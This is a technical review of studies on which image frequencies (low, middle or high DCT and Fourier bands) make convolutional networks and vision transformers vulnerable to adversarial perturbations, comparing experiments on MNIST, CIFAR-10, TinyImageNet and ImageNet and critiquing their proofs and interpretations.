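They first tried the method on artificial data with 100 dimensions. One dimension predicted the label and the rest held noise. A fully connected network (one in which every unit receives every input) had a median margin of 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 in the other 99 dimensions together. In three dimensions chosen at random from those 99, the median margin was 102, so the network had almost stopped responding to the useless directions. But in three random directions in the full 100-dimensional space, the median was 27.9, because random directions always overlap a little with the informative one.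 The method can therefore tell useful directions from useless ones only if the researcher measures along directions that roughly match the features.

Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative in photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins in square blocks of DCT coefficients, moving along the diagonal of the coefficient table from the lowest frequencies to the highest. As a check, they repeated the measurement with random directions instead of DCT blocks, and all the margins were about the same size.

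On MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and ImageNet, the margins were small in the low-frequency blocks and large in the high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10 they were nearly flat across the spectrum. These results suggest that the MNIST and ImageNet networks rely mostly on low frequencies, while the CIFAR-10 networks rely on all frequencies. Within each dataset, the different convolutional networks tested showed much the same pattern.

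All the blocks for a dataset have the same size, so the margins compare equal numbers of waves. But an attacker can combine many fine blocks, as with the single waves of a heat map. Each ImageNet block is 16 by 16, so the 224 by 224 table holds 196 of them. Suppose that a linear score has a margin of 1 in the coarsest block and 10 in each of the others. An attacker who uses the other 195 together needs a perturbation of only 10/√195, or about 0.7. A network can therefore be more vulnerable to fine waves than to coarse ones even when each fine block has a larger margin.

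### Swapping low and high frequencies

Large margins at high frequencies could be a property of convolutional networks. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues flipped each image's table of DCT coefficients vertically and horizontally, so that the lowest frequency took the place of the highest, and trained new networks on the flipped data.

This swap loses no information, and the distance between any two images stays the same. What it does to the pixels follows from the cosine formula. In one dimension, the coefficient that used to belong to wave k now multiplies wave N − 1 − k, and

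$$\cos\frac{(2m+1)(N-1-k)\pi}{2N} = (-1)^m \sin\frac{(2m+1)(k+1)\pi}{2N}$$

Each cosine becomes a sine of almost the same frequency, multiplied by (−1)^m, which reverses the sign at every second pixel. A flipped photograph is therefore a smeared version of the original with its signs reversed in a one-pixel chequerboard pattern. Neighbouring pixels still mostly belong to the same part of the object, which is probably why convolutional networks can learn from such images.

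The networks learned quite well. Accuracy on MNIST did not change, and on CIFAR-10 it fell by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the network. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 68.1 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent on ordinary images, but its training ended after 68 of the planned 90 passes through the data.

On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins changed with the data. Networks trained on flipped images had small margins at high frequencies and large ones at low frequencies, although the new pattern was not an exact reversal of the original. The margins on CIFAR-10 showed little change because they were already flat.

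The flip shows that a convolutional network is not always most sensitive to the same band. With the same design and the same kind of training, the sensitive band moved to the other end of the spectrum. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks are sensitive to the frequencies that carry information about the label.

The swap alone does not prove this, because it moves two properties at once. In a photograph, the coarse coefficients carry a lot of label information and are also by far the largest. After the flip, the fine waves have both properties, so margins that followed coefficient size would have flipped too. The swap also does not rule out an effect of architecture. All the networks trained on flipped images were convolutional, so an influence they share would not show up as a difference between them.

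### Taking the information away

In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed information instead of moving it. They trained a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer CNN, on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the coarsest quarter of the DCT coefficients. The network's margins at high frequencies became large, and the margin in the finest block was above 5 for 95 per cent of the test images. Its accuracy on whole images was 89.7 per cent, compared with 93.0 per cent after training on whole images.

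A network can also lose its sensitivity later. They took the network trained on whole images and continued training it for a few passes on the low-pass images, and its margins at high frequencies grew large as well. In a related test, they trained a network on low-pass and high-pass images together:

| Stage of training | Accuracy on low-pass images (%) | Accuracy on high-pass images (%) |
|---|---|---|
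| Both kinds of image | 86.6 | 57.3 |
| 30 more passes, low-pass only | 87.8 | 10.0 |
| 30 more passes, both kinds | 86.1 | 59.1 |

The boundaries at high frequencies disappeared in the middle stage, although keeping them would not have hurt performance on the low-pass images, and they returned in the last stage.

The measurements by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues don't fully support their claim that no high-frequency perturbation can change the answer of a network trained only on low-pass images. The deleted part of the CIFAR-10 table holds 768 coefficients per colour, as many as twelve of the 8 by 8 blocks they used for measuring. If a linear score had a margin of 5 in each of those blocks, an attacker using all twelve would need a perturbation of length only 5/√12, or about 1.4. That is not far above the L2 budget of 1 they use for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The possibility of such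 attacks also fits the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose ImageNet network trained below 15 cpi lost all its accuracy to attacks outside that band.

Networks trained on MNIST can be insensitive to frequencies that contain useful information. A ResNet-18 trained on digits with the low-frequency quarter of their coefficients removed reached 98.7 per cent accuracy on images filtered in the same way, so the high frequencies contain nearly everything needed to read a digit. Yet an ordinary network has large margins at those frequencies and hardly uses them. Where several bands carry the same information, as they do in most photographs, something other than that information has to determine which band the network uses.

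### What adversarial training does to the margins

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also measured adversarially trained networks, which had considerably larger margins than ordinary networks. The margins increased most at high frequencies on all three datasets.

This is odd, because the training perturbations were not at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, almost all of their energy was at low frequencies throughout training. On ImageNet, the ordinary network's margins at high frequencies were already much larger than any perturbation used in training.

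They explain it with another artificial dataset. Along one direction, points of the two classes alternate in steps of 10, so a network can separate them only with a complicated striped rule. Along a second direction, a single cut through a tiny gap of adjustable size separates the classes. When the points lay less than 0.2 from the middle of the gap, the network used the stripes and barely used the gap. When they lay more than 0.5 away, it switched abruptly to the gap alone. Moving the points less than one unit along one direction had changed the margin along another. They suggest that adversarial training similarly makes the network drop its fine features through small, coarse changes to the images.

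The artificial data also show that a network's sensitivity, as measured by margins, does not depend only on the size of the coefficients. At a distance of 0.5, the gap was smaller than the random noise in the remaining directions, but the network still relied on it because it made the problem simple.

For real images, a simpler explanation may be that adversarial training prevents the network from ever becoming sensitive to high frequencies, so the perturbations never have much high-frequency energy. Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 throughout its training on CIFAR-10 and found that the perturbations were mostly low-frequency early on and moved to higher frequencies later. Adversarial training attacks the network from the start, before this shift occurs.

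On flipped CIFAR-10 images the pattern reversed. The training perturbations concentrated at high frequencies, and the adversarially trained networks had their largest margins at low ones. This is a serious problem for the idea that adversarial training inherently favours low frequencies. It favours them in photographs because of how photographs distribute their information and energy across frequencies.

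### Why margins and heat maps disagree

The margins seem to contradict the Fourier heat maps. On ImageNet, an ordinary network has its smallest margins at low frequencies, but its heat map shows errors mostly at higher frequencies and the fewest at the lowest.

The two measurements ask for different things. A margin is the length of the best-chosen perturbation within a block, found separately for each image. A heat map gives the error rate after adding one wave with a random sign and a fixed, large length. Take a linear score that has to move by 10 before the decision changes, and two blocks of 64 waves each, with invented weights:

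| | Coarse block | Fine block |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One wave has 10, the other 63 have 0 | All 64 waves have 0.8 |
| Margin | 10/10 = 1 | 10/(0.8 × √64) ≈ 1.6 |
| Effect of one wave of length 16 | 160 for one wave, 0 for the rest | 12.8 for every wave |
| Share of waves that cause errors on a heat map | 1 in 64 | All |

A length of 16 is close to the one Yin and colleagues used on ImageNet. A wave that causes errors does so half the time, when its sign is unfavourable. The margin and the heat map are both correct, but they rank the blocks differently. The coarse block has the smaller margin, so a deliberate attacker would start there, while the fine block looks far worse on the heat map.

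A further reason is that real networks are not linear. The margin describes the network close to the image, while the heat map describes it many times farther away. A network that has learned to tolerate large, arbitrary coarse waves can still change its answer after a small coarse change of exactly the right shape, such as one that makes a cat's outline slightly more like a dog's.

### Why convolutions might favour fine waves

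Ortega Caro and colleagues start from the fact that a large network can fit its training images in many different ways. The architecture partly determines which of these solutions training finds. This preference, called an implicit bias, acts without an added penalty or rule.

Their starting point is a theoretical result from 2018 by Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues about linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps. Such a network amounts to one list of weights β, so its score is β·x. If the layers are fully connected, training settles on the solution with the smallest L2 length of β, however many layers there are. If they are convolutions whose kernels are as wide as the image, it settles on the solution that minimises

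$$\|\hat{\beta}\|_{2/L} = \Big(\sum_u |\hat{\beta}(u)|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2}$$

where β̂(u) is the strength of wave u in the weights and L is the number of layers. With two layers this is just the sum of the strengths. A rule that uses one wave at strength 1 and a rule that uses four waves at strength 0.5 have the same L2 length, but the sums are 1 and 2, so the convolutional network prefers the single wave. With more layers the preference for few waves becomes stronger.

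This bias favours using few frequencies, but not high ones in particular. Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the preference for high frequencies by kernel size. Ordinary CNNs use kernels only a few pixels wide, and by the Fourier uncertainty principle a pattern confined to a few pixels must spread over many frequencies. For example, a smoothing kernel with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ still passes a wave of half the maximum frequency at half its strength. Their theorem states that shrinking the kernels shifts the energy of β towards high frequencies. They expect adversarial perturbations to shift the same way, since a perturbation exploits the weights.

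The proof does not quite show that narrow kernels favor high frequencies. The uncertainty principle implies that a narrow kernel must spread its energy over many frequencies, so it cannot be purely high-frequency. Most of the frequencies in an image are high, so much of the energy does fall there, but this is a weaker result than a preference for high frequencies.

The step from one layer to several is also faulty. According to the proof, the low-frequency share of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' shares. Suppose two identical layers each pass a coarse wave at strength 0.8 and a fine wave at 0.6. Each has a low-frequency share of 0.8, so the network's share should be at most 0.64. But together the layers pass the waves at 0.64 and 0.36, which gives a share of 0.87, so stacking layers can make a network smoother than any one of them. Because the proof fails, the evidence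 for the bias has to come from the experiments.

### Tests of the architecture

On CIFAR-10, Ortega Caro and colleagues compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks with image-wide kernels, ordinary convolutional networks with small kernels, and locally connected networks. Locally connected networks also process small patches, but they learn separate weights for each position, while convolutions reuse the same weights everywhere. The researchers attacked every network with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255 and took the Fourier transform of the perturbations.

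The ordinary convolutional networks had the most high-frequency energy in both their weights and their perturbations, and more so with three hidden layers than with one. The locally connected networks had clearly less, so small patches alone do not produce the effect. In greyscale versions of the experiment with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide, the share of high-frequency energy in the weights fell as the kernels grew. However, the weights and perturbations matched only loosely, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.50 (1 is a perfect match).

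In the most direct test, the researchers added a faint pattern, different for each class, to every training and test image. The pattern was confined to a ring of low, middle or high frequencies. A network that learns to detect it can classify perfectly. The table gives accuracies in per cent for three-layer linear networks. Most of the figures for images without the pattern come from the journal version of the study, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024).

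| Network | No pattern | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41 | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| Convolutional, image-wide kernels | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Locally connected | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Convolutional, small kernels | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |

Every network detected the low-frequency pattern, but only the ordinary convolutional network fully used the others. With a single layer, that network scored only 50.0 and 53.6 per cent, so depth matters here too.

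This is good evidence that architecture matters, because the images are the same in every row and, with a fully connected last layer, all four networks can in principle represent almost any linear score. The networks differ in the solution that training finds. The evidence is limited because the networks are linear and classify fewer than half of the ordinary images correctly, and because the pattern is identical in every image of a class, unlike any natural feature.

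The bias also depends on the data. On MNIST, the four kinds of network had similar perturbations, which Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute to a lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits. The high-pass experiment on MNIST contradicts this explanation, since a ResNet-18 classified almost every digit correctly from high frequencies alone. A better explanation may be that the low frequencies of MNIST are so easy to use that networks can classify the digits without the rest. When Ortega Caro and colleagues extended the comparison to five datasets, the differences between architectures were clearest on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, while the results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) were different.

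### Convolutional networks and transformers

If reused small kernels cause the bias, vision transformers should show less of it, because they mostly work by comparing patches. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a ResNet-18 that they stopped training at a similar accuracy, near 80 per cent. The transformers' perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies, and larger patches gave lower frequencies. A ResNet's perturbations move to higher frequencies as it trains, so stopping it early should, if anything, have narrowed the difference.

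A transformer's first layer still works like a convolution, applying the same weights to every patch. When Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations moved to lower frequencies again. They found the same ordering among pretrained ImageNet networks, where perturbations had the highest frequencies for pure convolutional networks, the lowest for transformers, and intermediate frequencies for mixtures of the two. Those networks also differ in training, so the CIFAR-10 comparison better isolates the effect of architecture.

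Changing the architecture moved the perturbations to another part of the spectrum but left the networks about as easy to fool. The attack succeeded on 99.7 to 100 per cent of images for every architecture, so this comparison holds only at a perturbation budget where the attack nearly always works.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They made adversarial images with four kinds of attack, removed all frequencies above a cut-off, and tested networks on the filtered images, raising the cut-off step by step. The experiments covered four convolutional networks and three transformers on CIFAR-10, with further tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

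With low-pass filtering, the convolutional networks were almost equally accurate on adversarial and clean images at the lowest cut-offs. As the cut-off rose, accuracy on the adversarial images climbed to about 40 per cent because more of the object was visible, then fell to zero as more of the perturbation returned. The transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on adversarial images even at the lowest cut-offs, and their accuracy on these images began to fall at low and middle frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack works through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies in transformers.

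They also exchanged frequency bands between clean and adversarial images for a ResNet-18. The middle and high bands of the adversarial images caused errors in the ordinary network, while the low and middle bands caused errors in an adversarially trained one. This test is stronger than blurring because the network still classifies a complete image, but they ran it only on convolutional networks.

Both tests start from finished adversarial images, so they show which frequencies an unrestricted attack had its effect in, but give little evidence of what an attacker could do with one band. Zhang and colleagues fooled a convolutional network on most images using only low-frequency waves. Chen and colleagues advise concentrating defences for convolutional networks on middle and high frequencies, which would leave those networks open to this attack.

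### Weighing the two

Each group varied one factor and found that it mattered, so the results don't contradict each other. The flip completely changed which end of the spectrum was sensitive, while changes of architecture mostly shifted the balance between bands. This suggests that the data has the stronger influence, but the architecture can matter more on ordinary photographs than on flipped ones, because ordinary photographs carry usable information in every band.

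The experiments of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also contain some evidence that architecture matters. They took three convolutional networks trained on whole CIFAR-10 images, all between 89 and 93 per cent accurate, and tested them on low-pass versions of the images. VGG-19 kept 61.4 per cent accuracy, ResNet-18 47.0 per cent and DenseNet-121 only 27.5 per cent. The networks relied on high frequencies to very different degrees, even though their training data were identical.

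Flipping the images also made adversarial training less effective. Under attack, the same three networks were 50, 52 and 55 per cent accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 and 36, 37 and 42 per cent accurate on the flipped version. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues transformed the allowed perturbations along with the images, so the attacker had the same options in both cases. A learner with no preference among frequencies would have done equally well on both. The drop in accuracy must therefore come from the design of the networks or from training settings that suit ordinary images and were not retuned. The drop also conflicts with a simple reading of the convolutional bias, under which a network that favours fine waves ought to benefit when the strongest signal moves there.

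An experiment that varied both data and architecture would better separate their effects. One could train convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks on ordinary and on flipped photographs, then measure their margins in each frequency band. If only the data mattered, all three types of network would show the same margins and the same reversal on flipped photographs. If small convolutions also push networks toward high frequencies, the convolutional networks should have smaller high-frequency margins than the others on both versions of the images.

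## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet compared band by band

Many of the results that place adversarial vulnerability at high frequencies come from CIFAR-10. In *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* (2023, first released in 2021 as *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues argue that these results reflect that dataset and do not carry over to larger photographs. They made the same measurements on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-pixel images, and concluded that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset.

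They trace the high-frequency view to two observations. People can't see the perturbations, which suggests fine noise, and early defences that blurred or compressed images seemed to work, mostly on CIFAR-10. They add that the opposite test, deleting low frequencies to see whether the perturbation is there, would not work. It also deletes much of what the network needs to recognise the object, so accuracy falls whether or not the perturbation is in those frequencies.

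### Measuring 64 frequencies

Maiya and colleagues use JPEG's 8 by 8 table of DCT coefficients and number its 64 frequencies in a zigzag from 0, the coarsest, to 63. Most of their networks are ResNet-18s. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other two datasets.

Their first tool is what they call the perturbation gradient. They attack an image, take the network's highest output score y, and compute how fast y changes with each pixel of the perturbation δ. Then they apply the DCT to the result and average it over the validation images. The DCT of a pixel gradient is itself a meaningful gradient, as Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, prove for any transform A that preserves lengths. If x = Az, then

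$$\nabla_z\, y = A^{-1}\, \nabla_x\, y$$

So the transformed gradient gives the effect on y of a small change in each frequency coefficient.

Maiya and colleagues state that this quantity is proportional to the DCT of the perturbation, so it would show how the attack is distributed across frequencies. That holds for a single L2 step along the gradient of y, but not for an L-infinity attack, which takes the sign of the gradient and repeats the step many times. Their maps also use histogram equalisation, which spreads values evenly over the colour scale, so they show which frequencies rank highest but not by how much.

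The second tool is the band-limited version of PGD described earlier, with a DCT mask. It runs inside AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that set their step sizes automatically, because a badly chosen step size can make a network look more robust than it is. It keeps the sign step for compatibility with AutoAttack, although this step leaks energy into other bands.

Taking the sign of a single cosine leaks some of its energy to other frequencies. In a row of eight pixels, the sign of the finest cosine alternates from pixel to pixel. This pattern has 82 per cent of its energy at the finest frequency (index 7), 10 per cent at index 5 and the rest at indices 3 and 1. The cosine at index 1 leaks the same shares to higher frequencies. In two dimensions the shares multiply, so a wave that is finest in both directions keeps about two thirds of its energy at its original frequency.

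The third tool divides the 64 frequencies into four equal bands and, during training, deletes a randomly chosen share p of the frequencies in one band from the images. The network is then tested on images with no frequencies removed. With nine values of p and four bands, this required training 36 networks per dataset.

### Three datasets, two patterns

| | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
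| Largest gradients after natural training | High frequencies | Low to middle | Low to middle |
| Change after adversarial training | Move towards low frequencies | Become more concentrated | Become more concentrated |
| Accuracy lost when training drops 90% of the lowest band | About 2 points | About 10 points | About 35 points |

Attacks on one frequency at a time showed the same difference between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the naturally trained network was most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks and the adversarially trained one to low-frequency attacks. On the two larger datasets, adversarial training made the network more robust at every frequency without changing the overall trend. The gradient maps also looked much the same for VGG-16, another convolutional network, and under an L2 attack, which has no sign step.

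These results undercut the claim in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, based on CIFAR-10 alone, that adversarial training is a "frequency selector". Maiya and colleagues repeated that study's occlusion test on the larger datasets. There the scores already leaned towards low frequencies before adversarial training, and adversarial training changed them across the whole spectrum.

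The dropping experiment is weaker evidence of what a network uses than the table may suggest. The frequencies are deleted at random, so the network still sees some of the low band during training, and on CIFAR-10 that and the higher bands are nearly enough. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes to CIFAR-10's ten, so a network needs more information to tell them apart, and losing any important band should reduce accuracy more. On the two larger datasets, dropping most of the highest band had little or no effect, which fits the earlier finding that much of the information in fine waves is redundant.

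Krishnamachari and colleagues measured sensitivity in a similar way. They took the Fourier transform of the input gradient, summed its power over rings of equal distance from the centre, and reported each ring's share of the total. They found that ordinary ImageNet networks are sensitive to a wide range of frequencies. Both findings can be right, because a ring's total depends on how many coefficients it contains, whereas Maiya and colleagues map the coefficients one by one.

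### Adversarial training one band at a time

Maiya and colleagues then restricted the perturbations in adversarial training to one part of the spectrum. They trained one network for each of the four bands, then one for each of the 64 frequencies on each dataset. They attacked each of these 64 networks at every frequency.

On all three datasets, the networks were robust to attacks at the frequency they had trained on. Networks trained at middle or high frequencies also withstood attacks over a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while those trained at low frequencies withstood a narrower range. Robustness from training at middle frequencies transferred especially well, according to a poster by Maiya and colleagues.

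The sign step can't explain why middle frequencies transfer better than low ones. It could account for some of this transfer, because it leaks part of a perturbation into neighbouring frequencies, so the network also trains on a little of those. But the leak is as large for a coarse wave as for a fine one, and a cosine at index 4, in the middle of the range, doesn't leak at all.

Maiya and colleagues present their low-frequency result as a correction to Yin and colleagues, who they say claimed that training on low-frequency perturbations does not protect a network at those frequencies. This misstates the earlier result, in which a network trained on fog noise became more robust to single low-frequency waves but not to fog. The training also differed, since Yin and colleagues used random noise, while Maiya and colleagues trained and tested with attacks on the same frequencies. A network can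 resist low-frequency attacks and still do poorly on fog, so the two results do not conflict. Settling whether low-frequency adversarial training helps with fog would require testing the band-trained networks on it.

### A frequency account of the accuracy trade-off

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. To find out whether this loss depends on which frequencies the training perturbs, Maiya and colleagues gave the four frequency bands perturbation budgets of ε, ε/2, ε/3 and ε/4. They trained one network with the largest budget in the lowest-frequency band and another with the largest in the highest-frequency band. For both, they used a method that reduces computation by reusing each gradient calculation to update the perturbation and the network.

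The network that favoured low frequencies behaved most like one with standard adversarial training. The one that favoured high frequencies was more accurate on clean images, except on CIFAR-10. The paper infers from this that a network needs adversarial training only at the frequencies that matter most for its dataset.

A second experiment used a single dial λ to mix a low-frequency step (frequencies 0 to 31) with a high-frequency one:

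$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{LF}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{HF})$$

On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness, although robustness on ImageNet dropped sharply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness first rose with λ and then fell steeply. The proposed explanation for both drops is that they come from neglecting frequencies the network is still sensitive to: high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and those between about 32 and 48 on ImageNet.

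The trade-off may reflect the strength of the training attack more than its frequency. If an ImageNet network hardly responds to high frequencies, perturbing them barely raises its loss, so training on the perturbed images is close to ordinary training and gives high clean accuracy but little robustness. Changing λ also changes the size of the step. When the two gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, the pixel moves by only |2λ − 1|α, which is zero at λ = 0.5. Comparing networks whose training attacks raised the loss by the same amount would show whether frequency has an effect separate from attack strength.

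### Two datasets with images of the same size

Networks trained on images of the same size can be vulnerable to different frequencies. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues, 2021) compared two datasets of 32-pixel images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). SVHN's average spectrum is concentrated in a narrow band of low frequencies, and a network trained on it kept its accuracy under low-pass filtering much better than one trained on CIFAR-10. Adding single waves with an L2 norm of 4, as in a Fourier heat map, caused errors mainly at low frequencies in the SVHN network and at both low and high frequencies in the CIFAR-10 network.

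They then trained networks to give similar outputs for an image and its filtered copies:

$$L = L_{CE}(x,y) + \lambda_1 \|f(x)-f(x^{low})\|_2^2 + \lambda_2 \|f(x)-f(x^{high})\|_2^2$$

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, f gives the network's raw output scores, and x^low and x^high are low-pass and high-pass copies of the image. Setting one of the λ weights to zero leaves a constraint on only one end of the spectrum. Small ImageNet, a dataset built for the study, has ten broad classes of 224-pixel photographs. The table shows the best accuracy in per cent across all tested cut-offs, under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.03.

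| Dataset | Image width | Low-pass constraint only | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 32 | 41 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 0 | 12 |
| Small ImageNet | 224 | 0 | 36 |

The same low-frequency constraint gave real robustness on SVHN and none on the other two datasets. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the difference to which frequencies carry useful information in each dataset. An SVHN network already relies on low frequencies and not high ones, so the constraint reinforces this, while a CIFAR-10 network still uses high frequencies that an attacker can change. When they trained the constrained network on low-pass CIFAR-10 images to rule out high frequencies, accuracy under attack reached at most 11 per cent. They call this slight but true robustness, though it is barely above chance.

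The SVHN result also depends strongly on the cut-off. Keeping a 12 by 12 square of the Fourier map gave 41 per cent, while a 20 by 20 square gave zero. The networks also differed (a VGG-style network for SVHN, a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNetV2 for Small ImageNet), which could explain part of the difference between datasets.

The constraints also had different effects when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, constraining the network to give similar outputs on high-pass copies had no effect by itself. Added to adversarial training, the best version raised accuracy under PGD from 55 to 60 per cent and left clean accuracy at 84 per cent. On SVHN, adding both constraints raised accuracy under PGD from 54 to 66 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by one point. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that adversarial training moves the network towards low frequencies, which changes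 the effect of adding a constraint.

### The dataset and the network's own bias

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used a ResNet-18 throughout for a better-controlled comparison. They computed PGD perturbations for test images, kept only the low-frequency or high-frequency part of each, and added it to the clean image. The high-frequency part did more damage than a low-frequency part of equal width on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

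CIFAR-100 contains 32-pixel colour photographs much like those in CIFAR-10, but sorted into 100 classes. Image size can't explain the difference between their curves, and the average spectrum probably can't either. The labels are the most likely cause, because a network that has to tell 100 classes apart may learn to use different patterns from similar pictures. This comparison is the cleanest evidence that the dataset matters, though it uses only one architecture and the curves may vary between training runs.

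They also argue that the dataset is half of the explanation and the network's frequency bias is the other half. To vary the bias, they trained a second network on low-pass images and a third with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The low-pass test images keep the central quarter of the Fourier components, and the attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | Training | Whole images | Low-pass images | Under PGD |
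|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Natural | 94.4 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| | Low-pass images | 92.0 | 91.5 | 0.05 |
| | Adversarial | 82.0 | 78.6 | 51.7 |
| TinyImageNet | Natural | 60.5 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| | Low-pass images | 55.8 | 56.8 | 0.0 |
| | Adversarial | 46.6 | 32.2 | 23.3 |

On the same test images, perturbations against the low-pass network were more concentrated at low frequencies than those against the natural one. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet they formed a visible square at the edges of the training filter. Binxiao Huang and colleagues conclude that an attack concentrates on the frequencies where the network is sensitive. This is nearly true by construction, since PGD follows the network's gradient, and the shift after adversarial training had already shown that the spectrum depends on the model. The last column gives a more useful result: the low-pass network relies on low frequencies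 about as much as the adversarially trained one, but has no robustness.

The TinyImageNet rows also complicate the claim that networks on the larger datasets already favour low frequencies. Without the finest three quarters of the components, the naturally trained network kept less than a third of its accuracy, and even the adversarially trained network lost 14 points, compared with about three on CIFAR-10. Unfamiliar blurring explains some of the loss, but both networks clearly use fine detail on TinyImageNet, even though the coarse part of a perturbation does more damage there. The frequencies a network uses on clean images can differ from those where a small attack hurts it most.

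### What "low" means on a larger image

Image size changes what each band means in these comparisons. If Maiya and colleagues apply the DCT separately to each 8 by 8 block, as their numbering implies, a given index stands for a fixed number of cycles per pixel, so its cycles per image (cpi) increase with image size. Their lowest band, frequencies 0 to 15, reaches about two cycles per eight pixels, which is 8 cpi on CIFAR-10, 16 on TinyImageNet and 56 on a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph. Measured in cpi, ImageNet's lowest band would include every frequency along the side of a CIFAR-10 image, where the limit is 16 cpi.

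For example, an attack on frequency 0 can only brighten or darken whole 8 by 8 pixel squares. On CIFAR-10 these form a 4 by 4 grid, which is much too coarse to draw an object, while on ImageNet they form a 28 by 28 grid, almost as detailed as a CIFAR-10 picture. The attacker controls one number per square and colour at that frequency, which gives 48 numbers on CIFAR-10 and 2,352 on ImageNet. Low-frequency attacks should therefore be more effective on ImageNet.

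The same problem affects heat maps. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet map shows only the central 63 by 63 positions, or about 8 per cent of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image. Its edges lie at 31 cpi, little more than a quarter of the way to the limit, so they don't represent high frequencies as the edges of the CIFAR-10 map do.

Larger images can seem more vulnerable at high frequencies under other measures. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) uses wavelets, which separate patterns by size, to split images into coarse and detailed parts. It reports how similar each part is before and after an attack, where 1 means that the pattern did not change. Under FGSM, a one-step attack, the coarse part scored 0.999 on both datasets, while the detailed part scored 0.79 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.66 for an ImageNet one. If the perturbation is unrelated to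 the detail it covers, it was about 0.8 times as strong as the detail on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 times as strong on ImageNet. Neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are more alike, so its finest detail is weaker and a similar perturbation changes it proportionally more.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether image size explains the difference. They shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, trained new networks on them and computed the gradient maps again. If sensitivity depended on cycles per image, shrinking should have shifted it towards high frequencies, as on CIFAR-10. They report that the behaviour stayed similar, which is good evidence that size is not the whole explanation. The contrast between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also supports this. But the test covers only the gradient maps, which show ranks, so it doesn't establish how much of the 35-point loss on ImageNet, or of the difference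 in single-frequency attacks, is due to size.

Network design often changes with image size too. A standard ResNet for ImageNet starts with a wide convolution and shrinks the image to a quarter of its width in the first few layers, which can weaken the highest frequencies before they reach the rest of the network. Versions for 32-pixel images usually don't have this early shrinking. A difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results can therefore come partly from these layers.

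### A transformer on ImageNet in 2026

More recently, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, averaged the Fourier transforms of 20-step PGD perturbations at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A standard ImageNet vision transformer with 16-pixel patches relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Its perturbations still had stronger middle-frequency content than those of the other two ImageNet models, an adversarially trained transformer and a simple classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model (a model that generates images by removing noise).

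This agrees with the "low to middle" result for ImageNet, despite a very different kind of network. It is weak evidence about the effect of the dataset alone, because the image size and the budget also changed. Every spectrum was also rescaled from 0 to 1, so the comparison covers the shape of the spectra but not their strength.

On CIFAR-10, Pin-Han Huang and colleagues found that perturbations against the diffusion-feature classifier had little high-frequency content, much like those against an adversarially trained network. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than a standard network, but was much less robust to larger ones than an adversarially trained network.

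## Training a model to prefer certain frequencies

Networks that resist attacks on photographs tend to depend on low frequencies. To test whether this dependence makes them robust, researchers have to create it and then attack the network. An early attempt smoothed a trained network's kernels, but most of the vulnerability remained. Later studies copied the frequency preferences of animal visual systems, filtered signals inside the network, or disrupted selected frequency bands in the training images.

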